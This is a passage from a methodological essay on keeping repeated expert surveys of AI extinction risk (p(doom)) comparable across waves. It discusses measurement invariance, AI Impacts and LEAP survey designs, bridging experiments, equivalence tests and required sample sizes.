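The mainstream position, stated by Putnick and Bornstein (2016) in *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, is that a construct can't be meaningfully compared across groups or occasions if it fails a test of measurement invariance. Opposition comes mostly from people who compare countries, where scalar invariance rarely holds.

The political scientist Christian Welzel has argued for years that measurement invariance tests reject useful measures. In a reply that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, he objects to judging measures mainly by "internal coherence", or how closely answers to the questions are related. A measure can fail that standard and still correlate strongly with what it ought to predict.

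Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) argue in *Non-Invariance?* that the failures can also arise for purely arithmetical reasons, because groups with very different averages will show different patterns of answers on a scale with fixed ends. For example, if everyone's p(doom) rises by 0.75 in log-odds, someone at 1% goes to 2%, someone at 5% to 10%, and someone at 50% to 68%. An analyst working in percentage points would see much larger changes among worried people and might conclude that the question had a different loading for them.

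Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that factor models for ordered categories already deal with the ends of the scale. They also argue that judging a measure by its relationships with other variables is circular, because comparing those relationships between groups already assumes that the measures are comparable. Two examples in their paper show that ignoring failures of invariance can distort conclusions substantially. In *Against the Mainstream* (2023), Welzel's group maintains that the failures are an artefact of arithmetic and offers a mathematical proof and an empirical illustration. It also cites an analysis in its 2021 article, in which such failures did not affect how well its index of emancipative values explained and predicted other variables.

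Some failures do reflect differences in meaning. Leitgöb and colleagues describe a study in which people in six countries explained their answers to a question about the importance of civil disobedience. Only respondents in Canada and the US associated the term with violence. This is evidence that not every failure is arithmetic, though it doesn't show how many are.

Bratt compared simple averages of survey questions with a factor model that allowed for imperfect invariance, using data on social and political trust from 546,954 respondents across 39 countries and 11 rounds of the European Social Survey. The two methods gave nearly the same country scores, although the averages can make the results look more certain than they are. He also concluded that a measure can pass an invariance test without being equivalent across countries. He was cautious about extending these results to other data.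 Trust, which the survey measures with several questions, is also an easier case than a single question about extinction.

Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke, whom Bratt counts among the sharpest critics, think invariance tests are useful for spotting odd questions but can't replace the harder, non-statistical work of showing that questions mean the same thing to different people. There is also no neutral way to compare groups once a test has failed. In the example with four questions, treating three as anchors gives a real change of 0.10, while giving all four equal weight gives 0.26. The second figure is just as defensible if the general question rose because it measures a kind of worry that the others don't. An analyst can't choose between the figures without knowing why that question rose.

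The critics are right that failing an invariance test wouldn't prove that respondents had changed how they read the p(doom) question. Bratt reports a less convincing claim from Welzel's group, that averaging over many people solves the problem. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but not a drift shared by all respondents. Checking p(doom) against answers to other questions helps somewhat. If researchers had really become twice as worried in 2024, more of them should have wanted AI to slow down, but the share who did barely changed. Meuleman and colleagues would point out that this check assumes the question about slowing down worked the same way in both years.

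### Has anyone tested it?

No published p(doom) survey appears to have tested invariance across waves. In 2023, Grace and colleagues kept most of their questions identical and checked whether the change of sample mattered, but neither step shows whether respondents interpreted the questions the same way in each wave.

*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) comes closest to testing invariance across survey waves. It measures how threatening people find AI in three areas of application. The researchers tested configural, metric and scalar invariance across those areas, not across waves, and accepted partial scalar invariance after letting one intercept differ. The scale also doesn't ask for a probability of catastrophe.

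*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses the AIMS public-opinion survey, which includes a rating of extinction risk in a broader measure of perceived risk. The paper checks most of its combined measures with Cronbach's alpha, which shows how closely answers to a set of questions correlate at one time. Alpha can be high in every wave even while the intercepts of all the questions drift.

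Survey organisations often return to a subject without repeating enough questions to test for invariance. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (2026) looked for comparable questions about AI in four waves of the Pew Research Center's American panel, from November 2021 to August 2024. Of nine topics, two appeared in three waves and seven in only two. Six of the eight questions in the paper's main model didn't appear often enough to link the waves formally. AI Impacts is closer to being able to run such a test, because in 2023 nearly every respondent answered both the five-outcome question and one direct question about extinction. It could run the simplest of these tests if it added at least one more question about the same outcome and kept it unchanged from wave to wave.

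## How can a repeated survey keep its answers comparable?

To show that its questions work the same way from wave to wave, a p(doom) survey would have to keep at least one question unchanged, include others that help explain why answers moved, and measure the effect of any new wording before adopting it. The design below uses a panel because parts of it only work if the same people answer in every wave.

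### The questions

A repeated survey should keep one core question unchanged. AI Impacts' general extinction question is the obvious candidate, since it already has results from 2022, 2023 and 2024. But keeping it unchanged would also preserve its flaws. It has no deadline, and nobody knows how much of respondents' estimates refers to extinction and how much to disempowerment. Hillygus and Snell (2017) list this tension between continuity and innovation among the particular challenges of panel surveys. Adding other questions eases the tension, because they can cover what the core question leaves out.

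Organisers need to keep the question order, answer box and any background text the same in every wave, as well as the wording. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept nearly all its questions identical but changed their order and flow. Earlier questions can affect later answers, so the core question should always come before anything else about risk.

| No. | Event | Deadline |
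|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment (core question) | None |
| 2 | Same as 1 | By 2100 |
| 3 | Same as 1 | Next 10 years |
| 4 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2100 |
| 5 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | By 2100 |
| 6 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Next 10 years, and by 2100 |
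| 7 | Same as 2, assuming that such machines arrive by 2100 | By 2100 |

Questions 2 and 4 are nested, so a coherent respondent never gives question 4 a higher probability than question 2. If answers to question 2 double between waves while answers to question 4 stay the same, respondents either consider disempowerment more likely or read the word more broadly. Question 5 covers disasters that most people survive. A drawback of asking about several outcomes is that each definition may affect how people read the core question a year later.

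Questions 2 and 3 combine a fixed date with a rolling window. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Introducing Rolling Question Formats* uses a question about a six-month period to argue for windows of equal length. Asking the same question about a different six months gives a like-for-like comparison of the risk, but organisers have to keep reissuing it. Foretell, the forecasting platform that used the question, was on the fourth version of it, and forecasters had to start afresh each time without easy access to their previous forecasts.

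Hiding respondents' previous answers helps a survey track changing views, because people who see last year's answer may simply repeat it. But hiding those answers also increases noise from rounding. Organisers could hide them from most of the panel and show them to a small random group to measure the effect.

Questions 6 and 7 separate the arrival of powerful AI from the danger it would bring. If answers to question 3 rise along with the ten-year answers to question 6, while answers to question 7 stay the same, people expect the same danger sooner. Organisers can also check whether each person's answers are consistent, because the answer to question 2 should be at least the chance of arrival by 2100 multiplied by the answer to question 7. However, conditional questions are harder to answer. The forecast arrival date also depends heavily on whether a question mentions tasks or occupations,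 so organisers would have to keep that wording fixed as well.

Respondents give eight numbers in total. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) allows 30 to 40 minutes for five or six forecasts with written reasons, so eight would take close to an hour at that rate. Asking for reasons only on the core question would make the survey much shorter.

### One version per person

Organisers who want to compare versions of a question, such as one that asks for a percentage and one that asks for odds, should assign each person a version at random and keep them on it in every later wave. If someone switched versions, a change in their answer could come from the switch or from a change in their view. Grace and colleagues followed this rule within a single survey by giving each respondent the same format for all the timeline questions. They couldn't extend it across waves because their samples are new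 each time. Even in 2022, when AI Impacts reused its 2016 wording and its definition of an expert, most of the experts were new, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*.

Keeping respondents on the same version lets organisers measure the gap between versions in each wave. If the gap grows from 3 points one year to 8 the next, and the change is larger than chance would produce, at least one version has probably started to work differently. Splitting the sample makes the estimate for each version less precise. Organisers also need to check whether more people drop out of one version than another, since that would make the groups no longer comparable.

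Organisers can measure noise by putting the core question to roughly 100 panel members again two or three weeks later. An estimated reliability of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.58 to 0.79 with 100 people, and about 0.52 to 0.82 with 50. AI Impacts paid each respondent $50 for a whole survey in 2023, and at that rate retesting 100 people would cost $5,000. The timing is harder to arrange. If Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 had fallen between the two surveys, the retest would have measured people's reactions to the news as well as noise.

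Organisers also need to know how respondents interpreted the question. After respondents give their estimates, a follow-up could list several outcomes, such as literal extinction, a sudden takeover by AI, a gradual loss of control and a small group using AI to rule permanently, and ask which ones they had counted. Organisers could also use the Health and Retirement Study's check on whether people who answered 50% were just unsure.

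The list can cause the drift it is meant to detect, because people may start counting an outcome after seeing it there. Organisers could show the list to a different random fifth of the panel each year, so that everyone sees it once in five years. They could then compare people who had seen it with people who hadn't.

### When the wording has to change

Some wordings go out of date. Grace and colleagues report that between 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts made small edits to its descriptions of AI tasks to keep them accurate. If organisers replace an old question outright, they can't tell how much of the next change in answers comes from the new wording. A bridging experiment avoids this by giving both versions to random halves of the sample in one wave, as in this invented example:

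| Wave | Mean answer, old wording | Mean answer, new wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 16% | |
| 2027 | 17% | 20% |
| 2028 | | 21% |

The mean rises by 5 points between 2026, when the survey uses the old wording, and 2028, when it uses the new one. In 2027, randomly chosen halves of one sample answer the two versions at the same time, so the 3-point gap between them comes from the wording. Within each wording, the mean rises by 1 point a year, so the real rise is 2 points. Organisers have to run this experiment before they drop the old version, because they can't ask the new one in an earlier wave.

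The linked figure is less precise than an unbroken series because it combines four averages, two of them from half-samples. If each wave recruits 1,000 new people and answers have a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, a survey that keeps the same question has an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 2.9 points over two years. With the bridge, the rise must be 5.0 points for the same chance of detection.

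The method also assumes that the new wording still added 3 points in 2028. Running both versions for two waves instead of one would test this. The effect may differ in size between people who give low answers and those who give high ones, so organisers should compare the whole distributions as well as the averages.

### Not significant is not the same as equivalent

AI Impacts ran a small bridging experiment in 2023 after adding a fifth example, about finding and reducing bias in AI models, to its definition of "AI safety research". Some respondents saw the old definition and others the new one, and both groups said how much society should prioritise such research, from "much less" to "much more". Their average answers differed by 0.03 standard deviations, which was not significant (p = 0.564), so Grace and colleagues combined the groups, for a total of 1,329 answers.

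A p-value of 0.564 means that if the two definitions worked identically, chance would produce a gap at least this large 56% of the time. It doesn't show that they do work identically, because a survey with very few respondents can easily miss a real difference. If only 60 people had answered and the p-value had been the same, the new definition could plausibly have shifted answers by more than half a standard deviation.

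In an equivalence test, researchers start from the opposite assumption, that the two versions differ by at least a margin that matters, and test whether the data rule this out. They usually calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check whether all of it lies within the margin. They have to choose the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick one wide enough for their data to pass.

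If the two groups in the 2023 experiment were about the same size, the interval runs from −0.12 to 0.06 standard deviations. The two definitions are therefore equivalent with a margin of 0.2, conventionally a small effect, but not with a margin of 0.1. Combining the groups was reasonable for the main result, that 70% of respondents wanted to prioritise safety research more. It is less clearly reasonable for the change since 2022, because the share rose only slightly and a small wording effect could produce a rise of that size.

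The same test is less reassuring for p(doom). In 2023, the means for the general and 100-year versions of the extinction question differed by 1.8 points, which isn't significant at the usual 5% level either (p is about 0.09). But the 90% interval for the difference runs from 0 to 3.6 points, so the versions fail a test with a margin of 3 points. Combining them would mean ignoring an effect that could be larger than the rise in the general version's mean from 2023 to 2024.

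### How many people does a bridge need?

To have an 80% chance of detecting a version effect of d points, at the 5% significance level, each version needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d²

respondents. With an SD of 23 and an effect of 3 points, that is about 920 people per version. If everyone answers both versions, the 2 disappears and the SD is that of the differences between each person's two answers. If that is 10 points, about 90 people are enough.

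The 10-point SD is an optimistic assumption, because it would require people's answers to the two versions to correlate at about 0.9. A more cautious correlation of 0.7 gives an SD of about 18 points and requires a sample of about 280. A panel could instead give each person one version and adjust for their answer to the core question in the previous wave, which would remove some of the lasting disagreement between people from the comparison.

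| Design | People needed to detect 3 points | Smallest effect 300 people can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | 1,840 | 7.4 points |
| Separate groups, adjusted for last wave's answer (correlation 0.7) | 940 | 5.3 points |
| Same people, correlation 0.7 | 280 | 2.9 points |
| Same people, correlation 0.9 | 90 | 1.6 points |

The first row shows that separate groups can miss modest wording effects in a field of a few hundred people, such as AI safety research. Even if all 300 members of a field replied, separate groups could reliably detect only wording effects of 7.4 points or more. The gap between AI Impacts' general and control versions was 3.2 points in 2023. Showing that two versions are equivalent within a 3-point margin takes slightly more people than detecting a 3-point difference, about 1,010 per group if there is no true difference.

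A small field therefore has to ask the same people both versions, but the first answer may anchor the second, and many people will remember what they said and repeat it. If the new wording adds 3 points and 40% of people repeat their first answer, the average difference shrinks to 1.8 points. Repeated answers also reduce the spread of the differences, which makes the result look more precise. An equivalence test on such data could pass mainly because people remembered their first answers. Asking both versions could also exaggerate the difference, since people who see two similar questions may assume that the organisers expect different answers.

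Putting a few weeks between the versions should weaken both effects, and randomising which version comes first would show whether the order matters. Another random group should answer the old version both times, because some answers will change even when the wording doesn't. This group makes the survey more expensive. If the differences between each person's two answers have an SD of 10 points, each group needs about 175 people to detect a 3-point effect, and if the SD is 18, each needs about 550. Small surveys should probably avoid rewording the core question, or accept that they can detect only large effects.

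### LEAP as it stands

LEAP already has several of these features. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to survey the panel roughly monthly for three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that some questions appear only once, while the panel should answer others every year. The first repeat came in Wave 8, when panellists again forecast AI's impact on society by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. They had first answered that question in the summer of 2025. The catastrophe question was first asked in Wave 9, in May and June 2026, so a yearly repeat could not measure any change before mid-2027.

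The institute doesn't promise to keep repeated questions the same. Murphy and colleagues describe being able to "improve and adjust" them in later years as a benefit of the panel. Changing questions makes sense for a project that wants accurate forecasts, but it would make answers from different years hard to compare unless the survey asked the old and new versions at the same time. LEAP could do this, since the team already runs experiments on the order of options and the default values in its forecasting tool, and plans others on wording.

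Background information can also change between waves. LEAP shows panellists past figures with some questions. One question, about the share of US work hours done with the help of generative AI, gave a baseline of 2%, but a later version of the source suggests about 4.1%. If the institute corrects the baseline when it repeats the question, forecasts may rise because the starting point is higher. Repeating the old figure would mislead panellists, and showing it to only some of them to measure its effect would be hard to justify for the same reason. For p(doom), it is simpler to show no figures.

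How LEAP settles its questions also affects their wording. The team uses outside data where it can. Otherwise, it asks the panel on the closing date to estimate the true value, and it may later score some forecasts against those of other panellists. Questions therefore need outcomes that somebody can check, such as the death of a tenth of humanity within five years. This leaves respondents less room to reinterpret the question from year to year, but it excludes permanent disempowerment, which is much harder to verify. As a result, LEAP can track the risk of mass death from AI but not p(doom) as AI Impacts asks about it.

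LEAP's catastrophe question does separate danger from timing to some extent. The panel's median for an AI-related catastrophe was 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). With slow AI progress the medians were 0.08% and 1%, and with rapid progress they were 1% and 5%. Leaving out the moderate scenario, the weight on rapid progress that would produce the overall figures is

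(0.3 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08) = 24% for 2030

(2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 25% for 2050

Medians don't combine exactly, and rounding could shift either result considerably, but the results for the two dates agree well. If the overall 2050 figure rose to 3% while the others stayed the same, the weight on rapid progress would have doubled to 50%. If the weight stayed at 25% but the figures for slow and rapid progress rose by half, to 1.5% and 7.5%, the overall figure would also reach 3%. A repeat survey could distinguish these explanations.

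LEAP asks about fixed dates, so its 2030 estimate should fall by nearly half by mid-2028 even if nobody changes their mind, assuming the risk is spread evenly over time. Asking about the next ten years as well would show whether such a fall reflected more than the passing of time.

The panel's membership is also changing. The number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by 4% between the second and third. Murphy and colleagues plan to monitor dropout, and they weight the answers to match the experts they invited. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement that aims to direct resources to where they do the most good, compared with 14% of those invited. The weighting made little difference to the results of the first three waves, but those waves had no questions about catastrophe. It could matter much more for p(doom),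 because the researchers also counted anyone who works on AI safety or existential risk as affiliated with effective altruism. Reports on repeated questions should therefore include the unweighted change among people who answered both times.

### Checking a claim that p(doom) has risen

Readers can check most claims about changes in p(doom) without any statistics, as long as the wording of both questions is available:

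- Did the same people answer both times? If not, look for differences in how the organisers chose them and how many replied.
- Was the question word for word the same, in the same place in the survey? If not, look for a bridging experiment.
- Did the outcome mean the same thing? Even when the words match, ask whether anyone checked how people read them.
- Was the deadline the same, and was it a date, a window or neither?
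- Was the answer format the same? Check whether people typed a percentage, chose a range or gave odds, and whether they saw examples first.
- Is the change still there on another scale? Compare the mean with the median, and percentage points with log-odds.

These checks also apply when estimates seem to show that experts have become less worried. The median expert in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 12% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, which is higher than LEAP's 2026 medians for both slow progress (2%) and rapid progress (10%). Giving rapid progress a weight of about a quarter would make LEAP's overall figure about 4%, a fall of 8 points or 1.2 in log-odds.

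The tournament and LEAP are comparable in outcome and deadline, but not in participants. The tournament recruited experts on particular risks, whereas LEAP gives equal weight to computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Tournament participants also spent months debating in teams, while LEAP panellists forecast alone. Either difference could explain the apparent fall. Superforecasters took part in both projects, so the institute could learn more by comparing the individual forecasts of any who answered both times.
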